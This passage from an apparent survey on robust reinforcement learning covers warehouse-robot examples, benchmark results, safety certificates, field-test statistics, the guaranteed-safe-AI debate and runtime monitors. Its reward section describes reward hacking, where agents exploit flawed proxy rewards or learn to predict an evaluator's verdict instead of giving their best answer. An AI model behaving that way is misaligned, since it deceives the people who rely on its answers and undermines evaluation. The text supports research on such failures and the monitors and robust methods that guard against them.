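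The full model also estimates how fast the network learns each feature and how much it confuses one with another. It uses 57 fitted parameters for all 298 agents. When Brown and Young fitted it only to agents with one training stage, it predicted the preferences of agents with two stages better than any alternative they tried. A version that ignored the order of training predicted them almost as well, so order explains only a small part of the variation.

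All the agents used the same type of network and learning algorithm, and each training sequence was run only once, so it is too early to rely on such predictions for a real robot. But the predictions could already suggest what to test. For example, a company that retrains a robot for a new station should check what it does when the old and new stations are both in view.

### When the reward itself is wrong

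The discussion so far has assumed that the reward is correct. Suppose the simulator's code gives a reward when the robot reaches certain coordinates at the end of the aisle, and nobody updates the code when the station moves. In the new layout, a robot that still goes to the end of the aisle then has zero regret, while one that delivers to the station has positive regret. Minimax regret training would reliably select the wrong behaviour. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a reliable reward in the rare situations where designers are likely to get it wrong.

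Human feedback can fail in the same way. Friedl and colleagues consider an agent that answers questions and earns reward when an evaluator judges the answer correct. If the evaluator is always right in training but makes mistakes elsewhere, training may produce an agent that predicts the evaluator's verdict instead of giving its own best guess. If the evaluator makes predictable mistakes during training, every agent that performs optimally predicts the verdict instead.

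One response is to put the reward in an uncertainty set too. This is mathematically easier than uncertainty about transitions. For a known kernel, let μ(s, a) be the discounted number of times the policy takes action a in state s, and let r(s, a) be the expected reward for doing so. The return is

$$R(\pi, r) = \sum_{s,a} \mu(s,a)\, r(s,a),$$

which is linear in the reward. Grand-Clément shows that the planner can therefore find the best worst-case policy for a finite list of rewards by linear programming, without assuming rectangularity. Rectangularity becomes necessary again when the transitions are uncertain as well.

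The resulting policy may hedge, like the robot at the two doors. If the designer doesn't know whether a customer wants bins at the station or at the end of the aisle, the policy with the best worst-case reward picks a destination at random on every trip. A robot that asked after its first trip whether the delivery was correct could earn almost twice as much reward.

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) builds a larger set for reward hacking, where an agent scores well on a flawed reward by doing something its designers did not want. The method starts from a reference policy whose behaviour is acceptable. The set contains every reward whose correlation with the flawed one is ρ over the situations the reference policy visits.

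Let m be the new policy's average flawed reward, in standard deviations above the reference policy's average. Let χ² measure how differently the two policies spread their time over states and actions. If the true reward is in the set, the improvement in true reward, in standard deviations, is at least

$$\rho\, m - \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - m^2}.$$

With ρ = 0.8, m = 1 and χ² = 2, the guaranteed improvement is 0.2. If the policy earns the same flawed reward but departs further from the reference policy, raising χ² to 5, the bound falls to −0.4. The method therefore rewards improvement but penalizes such departures. In tests on five environments, it achieved better worst-case returns than an earlier method that applied a similar penalty but relied on a single reward.

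The bound applies only if the new policy never does anything that the reference policy never does. In unfamiliar situations, which distribution shift often produces, the correlation doesn't limit how bad the true reward can be. Using a set of rewards also doesn't help when a network has learned a proxy for a correct reward, because the network is still corrected only in the situations it trains on.

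When the reward is in doubt, the size of a shortfall is also harder to interpret. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, point out that a result far below the best possible one may still be beneficial. They also reject the worst possible result as a standard, because it describes a malicious agent, while the usual concern is an agent that causes harm as a side effect. They propose two other reference points. The baseline value is the value of what happens if nobody deploys the agent. The orthogonal value is the value of a course of events unrelated to human preferences, as if all the useful order that people have created were gone.

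Suppose a warehouse is worth 100 a day without a robot (the baseline), 150 with the best possible robot, and 20 if its contents lay about at random (the orthogonal value). A robot that raises the value to 110 has a regret of 40 but is still worth having. One that lowers it to 99 does slight harm, comparable to knocking over a vase. One that lowers it to 30 loses 70 of the 80 points between the baseline and the orthogonal value, which is close to a catastrophe on this scale. A company can measure the baseline from its own records, but it would have to estimate the orthogonal value.

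## Testing robust agents under shift

Most trained networks have no robustness certificate, so engineers have to run the policy under changed conditions and measure what happens. These tests can disprove a claim of robustness but can't prove it, because the uncertainty set may contain a worse transition kernel that nobody tested.

### Designing the test

Engineers should freeze the policy before testing it. The benchmark suite *RRLS* (2024) uses "robustness" mainly to mean maintaining performance without further training, so a test that let the policy keep learning would not measure robustness in this sense. Changes to the reward need a different test, because a frozen policy no longer uses the reward. Chen and colleagues corrupt the reward during training and then test the policy on the original task.

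The test should vary one source of shift at a time and gradually make it more severe. For the warehouse robot, engineers could lower the floor's friction to 90%, 80%, 70% and 60% of normal, restore it, and then delay the brakes in similar steps. Some steps should lie inside the range the robot trained on and others beyond it. Chen and colleagues' test for a simulated humanoid, the Unitree G1, does this with 31 conditions. Two are nominal, six lie inside a reference training range, eighteen lie on its edge and five lie beyond it. For example, the range covers delays of 20 to 60 milliseconds, and the hardest test uses 80.

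Testing shifts one at a time can miss failures that occur only when they combine. Suppose the robot normally stops within 1 metre and keeps 1.8 metres away from any obstacle ahead. A wet floor adds 0.6 metres to its stopping distance, and late brakes add 0.4. It passes a test of either shift alone, but with both it needs 2 metres to stop and hits the obstacle.

The way engineers combine scores across test conditions can also change which policy ranks higher. A policy that scores 90 in three conditions and 10 in a fourth averages 70, which is higher than the average of a policy that scores 65 in all four. A robust planner would prefer the second policy because its worst score is higher. Safety violations need a separate score, since a policy can earn a high return despite them.

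The number of trials limits how low an accident rate a test can establish. In their main tests, Chen and colleagues train each method five times and run each resulting network for 20 episodes per condition. This is reasonable for comparing methods, but a company deploys one network, and 20 episodes without an accident are still consistent, at 95% confidence, with an accident rate of up to 14%.

### Twenty algorithms under 220 shifts

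RobustRLlib, which Chen and colleagues released in October 2026, is the broadest comparison so far. Its main test covers 14 robust and 6 standard algorithms in 220 changed conditions, across walking, manipulation, navigation and vehicle control. Half the conditions are for online algorithms, which learn by acting in a simulator, and half for offline ones, which learn from a fixed dataset. The benchmark converts each average return R̄ to a score

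$$S = 100\,\frac{\bar{R} - R_{\min}}{R_{\max} - R_{\min}},$$

where the two reference returns are the same for every method. On the walking tasks, 0 corresponds to a random policy and 100 to an expert.

Chen and colleagues group the conditions into four levels of severity. For the walking robots, the mildest level changes gravity, body shape or motor strength by 10%, and the most severe by 40%. Robust methods scored higher on average at every level, but their advantage fell from 10.3 points at the mildest level to 5.1 at the most severe. Both groups also scored lower at the most severe level than at the mildest.

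Some of this advantage comes from the algorithms that the robust methods build on. To show how much, the table compares the robust methods with their own base algorithms and with the average of all six standard algorithms.

| Family of robust methods | Gain over own base algorithm (95% interval) | Gain over the standard average |
|---|---|---|
| Online, changed learning rule | 5.5 (2.8 to 8.3) | 9.5 |
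| Online, changed training environment | 6.6 (3.8 to 9.6) | 9.6 |
| Offline, changed learning rule | 3.8 (0.8 to 6.4) | 2.9 |
| Offline, changed data | −0.1 (−2.7 to 2.1) | 7.6 |
| Offline, generative models of the future | 2.5 (−0.3 to 4.9) | 9.8 |

The generative methods have the largest gain over the standard average, but they all build on IQL, a strong offline algorithm, and improve on it by only 2.5 points. The online gains are clearer, but longer training may account for some of the gain from ATLA, which trains against an opponent that falsifies the agent's observations. ATLA trained for about 5 million steps and its base algorithm, PPO, for 2 million. Chen and colleagues kept this difference because the original ATLA experiments had it.

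The same severity level can also be further from one method's training conditions than from another's. DR-SAC, which adds domain randomization to the standard algorithm SAC, was trained on the walking tasks with changes of up to 10%, so the mildest level is at the edge of its training range and all stronger levels are outside it. Most other methods were trained only in the nominal environment or on data from it.

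A second test applied 22 perturbations to Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, separately for online and offline methods. The shift a method was designed for did not reliably predict where it would do best. DR-SAC, which randomizes physical parameters, led on changes in dynamics, as expected, but also on delays. ATLA-SA, a version of ATLA with memory and a penalty on unstable decisions, targets false observations but also led on disturbed actions.

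The third test applied several shifts at once to ATLA-SA and RORL, which Chen and colleagues describe as their strongest online and offline robust methods. In Hopper, it changed friction, mass and motor strength and added pushes, noisy commands and delays of one or two control steps. In Pusher, where a simulated arm moves an object to a target, it altered the dynamics, added sensor noise, made the control timing irregular and displaced the target.

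Both methods fell below half their nominal scores, and combining the sources of shift lowered scores more than any single source did. Changes in dynamics were the most harmful single source on both tasks. Delays alone reduced the Hopper score by about two-thirds, because a balancing robot falls when corrections come late. On Pusher, moving the target reduced the score by about a quarter.

Some of these conditions are extreme. Pusher's link masses ranged from 3% of normal to 32 times normal, so few real arms would face the full combination. The failure on Hopper is more worrying because its ranges are much narrower and come from a system for controlling real humanoids. Its link masses, for instance, stayed between 81% and 117% of normal.

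### Which methods plan against the worst transitions

Most of these methods are not robust MDP solvers. ATLA protects against false observations, and domain randomization maximizes average return across the training environments. RARL trains for the worst case over pushes of limited force, which an opponent applies to the robot. The 6.6-point gain in the table averages RARL's gain over PPO with DR-SAC's gain over SAC, so it cannot be used to tell whether training against an opponent works better than training with random variation.

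Robust fitted Q-iteration (RFQI) is the clearest example of robust planning over uncertainty sets. It learns from a fixed dataset and replaces the usual value update with a worst-case update over a total variation set around the recorded transitions. It solves a dual problem to find the worst case and represents the values with a neural network. Chen and colleagues set the radius to 0.5 on Hopper and on a task where a robot hand opens a door, and to 0.3 on the other four tasks.

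The averages in the table allow a rough estimate of how well it did, if each method counts equally within its family:

1. The generative methods are 9.8 points above the standard average and 2.5 above IQL, so IQL is about 7.3 above the standard average.
2. The offline version of ATLA is 3.8 points above IQL, or about 11.1 above the standard average.
3. That version shares its family with RORL and RFQI, and the three average 2.9, for a total of 8.7.
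4. RORL and RFQI therefore total about −2.4, which puts their average 1.2 points below the standard algorithms.

RORL is described as the strongest offline method, which suggests that it did at least as well as ATLA here. If so, RFQI was at least 13 points below the standard average. This result gives little support to worst-case updates in deep offline learning, but it doesn't show that the updates caused the shortfall. RFQI also differs from the other methods in its network design and base algorithm, and the library has no non-robust version of RFQI to compare it with. Running RFQI with a radius of zero would provide one.

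The large radii may also have hurt RFQI's performance. In the earlier ledge example, a radius of 0.3 would raise the worst-case chance of a fall from 2% to 32%. Hopper's radius is even larger and applies at every step of episodes that can last 1,000 steps. Testing several radii would show whether RFQI was too cautious.

RAMBO and ROMB come closer to worst-case planning than most of the others. Both learn a model of the environment from data, then adjust it to lower the policy's value, with a penalty if the model stops fitting the data. By the same arithmetic, RAMBO scores about 8 points above the standard average, close to plain IQL. On Walker2d, one of the walking tasks, RAMBO's adversarial weight was zero, so that result doesn't test training against an adversarial model. ROMB belongs to the generative family, and the interval for that family's gain over IQL includes zero.

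RobustRLlib gives good evidence that some kind of robust training often helps, but little evidence that the benefit comes from optimizing over a set of transition kernels. Its main score also averages over conditions, whereas a robust MDP maximizes the worst-case result. Comparing each method's lowest score within the uncertainty set it was designed for would test worst-case planning more fairly.

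### High returns and broken safety limits

Chen and colleagues also tested five algorithms on a simulated Franka robot arm that had to open a drawer. A separate cost measured how far the arm's joints went towards or past their limits, with a budget of 20 per episode. The fourteen test conditions lay outside a reference training range, with changes such as a heavier cabinet, a stiffer drawer or a longer delay.

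DR-PPO, which adds domain randomization to PPO, and SPiDR-PPO, the version of SPiDR built on PPO, both had a 99.6% success rate, so measuring success alone would not have distinguished them. But DR-PPO stayed within the cost budget in 0% of episodes, compared with 84% for SPiDR-PPO.

The comparison mainly shows that including the cost in training helps, because DR-PPO was not trained to limit it. As and colleagues test randomization more fairly by giving it the same cost limit as SPiDR. Domain randomization still exceeded the limit under the test conditions in all six of their simulated tasks, while SPiDR met it in all of them. RAMU, which uses a pessimistic estimate of both reward and cost under uncertain transitions, performed about as well as SPiDR on the standard control tasks. On a simulated race car, where the training simulator left out relevant physical effects, only SPiDR met the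 limit.

SPiDR limits only the expected cost, so a company that needs every drawer opening to stay within the cost budget would have to count the remaining 16% as failures.

The humanoid counted as safe if it stayed upright for 20 seconds with delays of 20 to 80 milliseconds. The two policies with the highest returns across conditions beyond the training range kept it upright in only about a quarter of these episodes. When Chen and colleagues also measured return under delay, SPiDR-PPO ranked first on both return and survival. Testing under delay revealed much more than the overall return did, which is a good reason to report results for each source of shift separately.

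The last test used π0.5, a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and instructions into robot movements. The model was fine-tuned on demonstrations of a two-armed robot inserting a battery into a computer mouse, then tested in simulation under eight kinds of shift. It kept 95% of its nominal performance under the largest change in gravity but only 33% under the strongest blur. That blur changed the image by only 13%, while a brightness change that altered the image seven times as much barely reduced performance.

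The size of a change is therefore a poor guide to its effect. A set defined by distance between images would treat the brightness change as far more serious than the blur. An uncertainty set over transitions would protect the model against the gravity change, which reduced its performance by 5%, but not against blur, which reduced it by two-thirds. Performance here meant how closely the robot's joints followed a recorded demonstration, so the figures don't give the chance of inserting the battery.

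### When the shift is already present in training

Some benchmarks expose the agent to the test conditions while it learns. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) includes more than sixty tasks with disturbances to observations, actions, rewards and the environment. It distinguishes in-training tests, where the disturbance is present from the start of training, from post-training tests, where the agent first encounters it at evaluation. Only post-training tests involve a distribution shift between learning and deployment.

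The difference was large for PPO on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. Random noise in its observations or actions lowered performance in both kinds of test, but performance fell faster when the noise appeared only after training. This supports the case for training with disturbances that engineers can foresee.

Gu and colleagues tested their robust baselines only during training. OMPO, a method designed to handle changing dynamics, did significantly worse when gravity and wind varied than when they stayed fixed. RSC, which tries to remove misleading correlations from the training data, gave steadier results than ATLA when the distance of a door and the height of its handle changed together. These experiments show how well the methods learn in a disturbed environment, but they are weak evidence of how a robot trained in one warehouse would perform in another.

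How engineers choose disturbances also affects the result. Gu and colleagues used a large language model to falsify a four-legged robot's state readings based on the task, the current state and the reward. These changes did more damage than uniform random noise in the same range, and the damage grew when the changes were more frequent. A test with random noise alone would have made the policy look safer. The language model is only one search method, though, and may miss the worst disturbance.

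### Adding robustness after training

Engineers can also try to make a finished agent more cautious while it runs. Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis (2026), in *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, add worst-case planning to an agent that learned a transition model during ordinary training. At each moment, the planner works as follows:

1. It generates possible action sequences, starting from the trained policy's suggestions.
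2. The learned model predicts the next state for each sequence.
3. The planner moves that prediction a limited distance in the direction that most lowers its estimated value.
4. It repeats the prediction and the change for up to N steps, stopping early if several versions of the learned model disagree too much.
5. It favours the sequences with the best pessimistic results and uses them to choose the next action.

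The planner computes

$$V_k(s_k) = r_k + \gamma V_{k+1}(s_{k+1}),$$

where s_{k+1} is the altered prediction. At the end of the plan it uses the value that the agent learned for the nominal environment. With N = 1 this is a single robust Bellman update applied to the nominal values. Longer plans have no such interpretation, because the planner picks each harmful change using nominal values and ignores later changes that Nature could make. A state that looks good in normal conditions may be very fragile, and this planner may overlook it.

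The method nevertheless reduced performance loss in every reported test on Hopper and on Reacher, a simulated arm. Herremans and colleagues changed Hopper's torso mass and friction, and Reacher's damping and motor gearing, one at a time and in pairs. On Hopper, longer plans helped. A larger radius also helped up to a point, but performance fell at the largest radius they tried.

They also ran the planner without the harmful changes to its predictions. In many tests, planning this way gave no benefit, which supports their claim that pessimism caused the improvement. On Reacher, however, planning alone helped considerably. Without stopping early, the robust planner did worse there than the original agent, because it found plans that worked only due to errors in the learned model.

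The main practical limit is speed. Planning 20 steps ahead on Hopper took 0.09 to 0.15 seconds per decision, depending on the graphics processor. Hopper's control step lasts 0.008 seconds, so this is 11 to 19 times too slow for real-time control. The main Hopper experiments planned even further ahead, at 40 steps. Planning on Reacher was faster, taking 0.014 to 0.024 seconds per decision. The approach suits a robot that can pause before a risky action much better than one that must keep its balance.

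Simpler additions can backfire. *RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026) tested filters that process an agent's observations before they reach the policy, using 192 combinations of attacks and filters on a simulated moon lander and a highway driving task. Some common filters did more harm than the attacks they were meant to stop. Averaging the last three observations worked consistently well, but it makes the policy's information slightly out of date. The paper tested only attacks on observations, so anyone who uses this filter on a fast robot should also test it with delays.

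### Randomization, worst-case training and adaptation on real robots

Domain randomization is the standard method for legged robots, according to *SHOES* (2026), a paper on improving such robots' skills through further training on hardware. Choosing the randomization ranges is much like choosing the radius of an uncertainty set. *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) warns that narrow ranges may not cover the gap between simulator and robot, while very broad ones can make the policy overcautious or unstable.

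An adaptive policy can cover a broad range of conditions without being equally cautious in all of them. In teacher-student training, a teacher policy learns in simulation with access to hidden facts such as the robot's load, and a student network then learns to infer them from recent states and actions. On the real robot, the student can take long steps with a light load and short steps with a heavy one, whereas a fixed robust policy without memory might always take short steps. But the student's inferences are reliable only in conditions like those in training.

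Queeney, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *GRAM*, combine adaptation with worst-case training in one policy for the Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot. The network makes several estimates of the hidden conditions from the robot's recent history. If they agree, the policy adapts to their average. If they disagree, it moves towards a robust mode that it learned while an opponent pushed the simulated robot in the most harmful directions. The weight on adaptation is

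$$\alpha = \exp\bigl(-\beta \max(\sigma^2 - \delta,\, 0)\bigr),$$

where σ² is the total variance of the estimates, δ is the variance the designer tolerates and β sets how quickly the policy changes mode. With δ = 0.5 and β = 2, a variance of 0.4 gives full adaptation. A variance of 2 cuts its weight to 5%, so the robot relies almost entirely on the robust mode.

Queeney and colleagues report strong performance inside and outside the training conditions, both in simulation and on the physical robot. The design combines adaptation with worst-case training because adaptation alone can fail in unfamiliar conditions and worst-case training alone sacrifices performance in familiar ones. It still depends on the network detecting unfamiliar conditions. An unusual load affects every step, so the robot's recent movements contain evidence of it, but they contain no evidence of a forklift coming round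 a corner until the collision.

The Go1 trials by As and colleagues, described earlier, don't show whether worst-case training or randomization works better, because RAMU had trained on a single simulator. The domain-randomized policy walked about as well as SPiDR. With both SAC and PPO as the learning algorithm, randomization met the safety limit only in simulation, so its violations are not specific to one algorithm.

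Engineers can also continue training on the real robot. *SHOES* presents this as complementary to domain randomization and cites a project in which a four-legged robot learned to walk from scratch in 20 minutes. It also warns that learning on hardware without a competent starting policy can require careful safety supervision. One humanoid project used a second robot's arm to protect the learner. Further training changes the policy, so engineers have to freeze the new version and repeat the tests, including those for shifts the extra training didn't cover.

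## What a worst-case certificate supports in a decision to deploy

A manager deciding whether to approve a robot needs to know how likely an accident is. A worst-case certificate gives an upper bound on that probability for every transition kernel in the uncertainty set, while tests estimate it only under the conditions that engineers tried.

Suppose the ledge is the only route to a new packing station. The company has padded the ground below, so a fall costs money but injures nobody, and it has made a business decision to accept falls on up to 7% of crossings. Robust planning certifies that same limit, but whether the certified figure applies to the real ledge depends on five conditions.

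### Five conditions behind the figure

| Condition | How a reader can check it | What the check may miss |
|---|---|---|
| The real kernel is in the set | Compare the set with measurements from the real floor | Conditions that have not occurred yet, such as a December frost |
| The states and outcomes are complete | Take every past accident and near miss and find its place in the model | Accidents that nobody has seen or imagined |
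| The cost function captures the harm | Score past accidents with it and compare the scores with people's judgement of severity | Harms that appear only once a policy has trained against the cost |
| The solver was exact, or its error has a known bound | Run the one-sweep check with a separate program | Errors in states that the check skips |
| The deployed policy is the one analysed | Compare a digital fingerprint of the installed file with that of the analysed file | Changes elsewhere in the robot |

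When the set comes from data, the first condition holds only with a stated confidence. Suppose the set misses the real kernel with probability at most α, and the robot might then fall every time. Over the whole process of collecting data, planning and driving, the chance of a fall is at most

$$(1-\alpha)\,p + \alpha,$$

where p is the certified limit. With p = 7% and α = 5%, this is 11.65%. If the certified limit is 0.1%, the result is still 5.1%, almost all of it from α. A certificate for a rare harm therefore needs a much higher confidence level than the usual 95%. At 99.9%, the figure falls to 0.2%.

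Schnitzer and colleagues point out that existing methods for complex requirements often assume the designer already knows which next states are possible. The solver can't detect a mistake in that assumption, so a reader of a certificate should check the assumption early.

The cost function can pass a check against old accidents and still fail later. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) warn in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that a measurable substitute for harm may match people's judgement in normal situations but stop matching it once a system optimizes against it. For example, if the cost counts contacts with the front bumper, a robot may learn to push pallets aside with its rear corner, which has no sensor. They also note that safety is sometimes easier to define for the whole system than for its parts. It is easier to specify that the robot touches nobody at more than walking pace than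 to define a correct camera reading.

The solver condition is harder to meet for networks than for tables. Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, argues that even a model with a few billion parameters is far too large for current verification tools. Proofs that assume exact arithmetic don't help either, because the real network computes with rounded numbers. In a table with a few thousand entries, rounding errors are tiny and an engineer can subtract a margin for them.

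Rounding can also break the last condition. Suppose a network scores "keep left" at 5.70 and "go straight" at 5.68, and engineers round its numbers to fit the robot's small computer. If that shifts each score by up to 0.03, the robot may go straight where the analysed policy kept left. Adding a safety layer that overrides some commands also changes the policy, even though the network file stays the same. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), the plan for a British research programme, notes that people who did not produce a proof need good reason to trust that it is about the system in front of them. Engineers can use a digital fingerprint to confirm that the network file is the one analysed, but this check won't detect physical changes such as a worn brake.

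### What field tests can confirm

Field tests check all five conditions at once, because the real robot meets the real floor. If each run fails independently with probability p, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the failure probability is below p, engineers need this chance to be at most 5%:

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}.$$

| Limit on the failure probability | Runs needed without a failure |
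|---|---|
| 7% | 42 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| One in a million | About 3 million |

The company could test the ledge certificate in a day or two, but a good robot can easily fail. If the simulator is right and the true chance of a fall is 2%, the robot completes 42 crossings without a fall only 43% of the time. The company could instead allow one fall and require 66 crossings, as long as it fixes that rule before the test starts.

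A fall during the 42 crossings does not refute the certificate either. If the true fall rate were 7%, the robot would fall about three times on average, and the probability of seven or more falls would be 2.6%. Seven or more falls would therefore be good evidence that the certificate is wrong, but one to six would not settle the question.

The runs also have to be independent. Suppose the robot falls on 1% of crossings in dry weeks and 15% in wet weeks, and half of all weeks are wet. Its average risk is 8%, above the limit. If engineers spread the 42 crossings over 42 randomly chosen weeks, the robot passes 3% of the time. If they run all 42 in one randomly chosen week, it passes 33% of the time, because it will probably pass if that week is dry.

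### Rare harms depend on a model

Suppose the company also requires that the robot hit a person on fewer than one trip in a thousand. To show this by testing, the company would need 2,995 trips without a collision, presumably with dummies in place of people. At 100 trips a day this takes a month, which is feasible. Testing for a limit of one in a million would take 82 years at the same rate.

Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without needing its test driver. They conclude that its failure rate is probably below one per million miles in the same conditions. "Probably" is about right, since the confidence in that bound is only 63% if failures occur independently at a constant rate. The car would have to cover three million miles without needing its driver to raise the confidence to 95%.

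Engineers can run fewer tests if they test a system's components and calculate its failure rate from theirs. Dalrymple and colleagues mention fault trees, which do this calculation. Suppose the robot hits a person only if two distance sensors both miss them. If each sensor misses at most one person in 32, and the misses are independent, both sensors miss at most one person in 1,024. Engineers can establish the two sensors' limits, at 95% confidence overall, with 117 tests of each sensor instead of 2,995 trips with the whole robot.

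The fault tree reduces the testing needed only because it assumes that the sensors fail independently. If dust blinds both sensors in 1% of encounters, the real rate is at least ten times the calculated one. The fault tree is a model, and like an uncertainty set it can omit whatever links two failures. Someone who needs to rule out very rare accidents therefore has to rely on a model, though tests can show whether its parts are roughly right.

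A shift after the test can make even a large sample irrelevant. In the self-driving example, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that human drivers might become more aggressive around the cars after getting used to them. Warehouse staff may likewise start walking in front of the robot once they learn that it always stops. If the distribution of whole runs moves by a total variation distance of δ, the failure probability can rise by as much as δ. A shift that affects 1% of trips could thus raise a 0.1% limit on the failure probability to 1.1%.

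Software updates have a similar effect. A company that installs a new policy every week and makes 100 trips a day gets only 700 trips from each version. If none of them fails, they support a limit of 0.43% on the failure rate. Pooling trips across versions would require an argument that the updates did not change the risk, which the test was meant to determine.

### Sampling warehouses instead of trips

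A company with hundreds of warehouses can freeze the policy, pick 42 sites at random, measure each floor and compute the policy's worst-case risk there. If all 42 pass, the company can be 95% confident that fewer than 7% of its sites would fail the same check. This guarantee covers many environments, unlike those of Schnitzer and colleagues, which concern many transitions in one environment.

The conclusion still depends on the check used at each site. If the models for all 42 sites omitted forklifts, every check would share that error. Replacing the computation with 42 real crossings per site would avoid this, but the robot would then have to make 1,764 crossings without a fall. A robot with a 2% risk of falling on each crossing would almost never manage that.

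The sample also has to represent the sites where the robot will work. If a new customer has a refrigerated warehouse, the company would have to measure that floor separately, because the earlier sites don't represent it. For ordinary sites, this method uses evidence instead of a guess to determine how much floors vary, and it doesn't require a probability distribution over floors.

### Guaranteed safe AI and its critics

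Dalrymple and colleagues propose basing the approval of powerful AI systems in general on such certificates. Their approach, the guaranteed safe AI discussed earlier, has three components. A world model describes how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines acceptable effects, and a verifier proves an upper bound on the probability that the system violates the specification. A robust constrained MDP is a small example, with the uncertainty set as part of the world model, the cost limit as the specification, and the worst-case calculation as the verifier.

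"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks verifiers from 0 to 10, with tests under randomized conditions at level 3 and a proved bound on the failure probability at level 9. It ranks world models separately from 0 to 5, with a trained simulator that nobody can inspect at level 1 and a causal model that experts have fully audited at level 3. A certificate can therefore combine a level 9 proof with a level 1 model. Someone deciding whether to deploy an agent with such a certificate should worry about the model, because a better proof would not correct it.

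Hatfield-Dodds similarly objects that the whole approach leaves the problem unsolved, because someone must then show that the world model matches the world closely enough. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the time on threat modelling, which means listing what could go wrong and why it would or would not be a problem. Other critics point to the Perseverance Mars lander. Engineers formally checked its software for internal faults, but the check did not cover the landing itself or a short circuit in the computer.

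Supporters reply that a world model has to be sound but doesn't have to be exact. A model that gives a temperature only as "below 50 degrees" is vague, but a proof based on it holds as long as the temperature stays below 50. An uncertainty set works the same way, though planning over it makes the agent more cautious. This answers the objection that the world is too complicated to model precisely, but it doesn't help with an outcome missing from the model, such as the forklifts in the corridor.

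Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that every approach to safety rests on beliefs about the world that may be wrong, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. That helps when the assumption is a single limit on how slippery the floor gets, but nobody is likely to check ten thousand limits on transition probabilities.

Small model errors also add up over a long task, as in Lobel and Parr's breakdown example. Dalrymple and colleagues apply the same calculation to safety proofs. For a proof covering a thousand steps to hold in reality with 99% probability, the model can have at most about a 1 in 100,000 chance of being wrong at each step.

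Many of the worst scenarios involve a very capable AI that reliably carries out complicated plans, and Dalrymple and colleagues infer from this that a sufficiently accurate world model must be possible. This inference seems weak because an agent needs only one plan that works, perhaps with corrections along the way, while a certificate has to cover every situation the system might meet. The argument also doesn't apply to a warehouse robot, which can break someone's leg without planning anything.

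Part of the disagreement comes from how people word the specification. Hatfield-Dodds criticizes a proposal for DNA synthesis machines that prove their products safe for humans as wildly beyond current biology. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a narrower device that provably cannot make certain pathogens, which mainly requires a list of those pathogens and a tamper-proof machine. In the warehouse, "the robot never harms anyone" is similarly hopeless to prove, but "the robot moves at no more than 0.3 metres per second within two metres of a detected person" is realistic. The narrower proof doesn't cover people the sensors fail to detect, and only threat modelling will identify that gap.

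Threat modelling lists the possible outcomes, and the worst-case calculation shows which of them matter most, so each depends on the other. In a fenced warehouse with known machines, the list may be complete enough to use. Even supporters do not expect the approach to work for chatbots, whose effects depend on what people do with the answers.

### The Safeguarded AI programme in 2026

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set up a £59 million programme, Safeguarded AI, partly to test these ideas in practice. The programme originally planned to demonstrate AI with quantitative safety guarantees in physical systems such as energy networks, but has since moved away from that plan.

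In November 2025 the programme dropped an £18 million machine-learning project. Dalrymple, then its director, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models were improving so fast that they would probably gain most of the needed skills anyway. The money went to tools for writing and checking formal models. ARIA's 2026 overview, *Safeguarded AI*, reports that the agency also cancelled a planned second round of physical applications and made cybersecurity the main focus. Ammann is now the director, and Dalrymple is a technical adviser.

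On its *Safeguarded AI* funding page, ARIA invites teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs, under clearly stated assumptions about attackers. A separate team then tries to break each verified system. ARIA's *Funded projects* still lists some active work closer to robotics, on certifying AI agents and on certificates for systems that involve chance. The programme ends in late 2027.

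There are good reasons to start with software. Ammann cites an earlier American programme whose verified components withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a manned helicopter. But designers can specify a program's inputs far more completely than they can specify a warehouse floor, so success with software will provide little evidence about whether anyone can build a sound model of the floor. ARIA attributes the change of plan to the pace of AI progress, so the change isn't evidence against such models either.

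Ammann expects that as proofs become easier to produce, trust will depend more on the specifications and assumptions, and therefore wants better tools for auditing them. This fits the warehouse case, because if AI can do the proving, people can spend their time checking the list of harms and the assumptions about the floor and forklifts.

### Checking the model while the robot runs

A worst-case guarantee is conditional, and a monitor checks whether its conditions hold, which answers one critic's objection that monitoring a system would be pointless if its guarantee were real. Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, gives the example of a self-driving car approved for certain weather and sensor quality. When visibility drops, the car has to detect the change and determine how it affects safety. Models trained for prediction usually don't contain the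 limits needed for the second step.

Zou also warns that a planner, a simulator, a monitor and a safety report may each define the operating limits differently. Suppose the planner assumes that the brakes can always slow the robot by at least 1 metre per second every second, while the monitor sounds an alarm only below 0.8. On a floor that allows only 0.9, the certificate no longer applies, but no alarm sounds. The easiest fix is to have the monitor read its threshold from the file that defines the uncertainty set.

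The betting monitors described earlier learn from transitions, so they may need several falls before they raise an alarm. A brake test at the start of each shift measures the same floor without any falls, takes a few seconds, and gives a number that engineers can compare with the uncertainty set. Tests like this work only for dangers that have a measurable cause, and they can miss a puddle further down the aisle.

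An alarm is useful only if the robot can do something safe next. Both Dalrymple and colleagues and Ammann describe systems with a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller. In one version, the main controller needs no proof of its own. Engineers first compute the recoverable states, from which the backup keeps the worst-case chance of an accident below some limit p. The robot then repeats three steps:

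1. The main controller proposes an action.
2. The monitor checks whether every next state that the model allows is recoverable.
3. If so, the robot takes the action. Otherwise the backup takes over.

Suppose the robot drives towards the ledge at 2 metres per second, makes a decision every tenth of a second, and can slow by at least 1 metre per second every second. It needs 2 metres to stop. At 2.3 metres from the edge, another step at full speed leaves 2.1 metres, so the monitor allows it. At 2.1 metres, another step would leave only 1.9, so the backup brakes and the robot stops 10 centimetres short.

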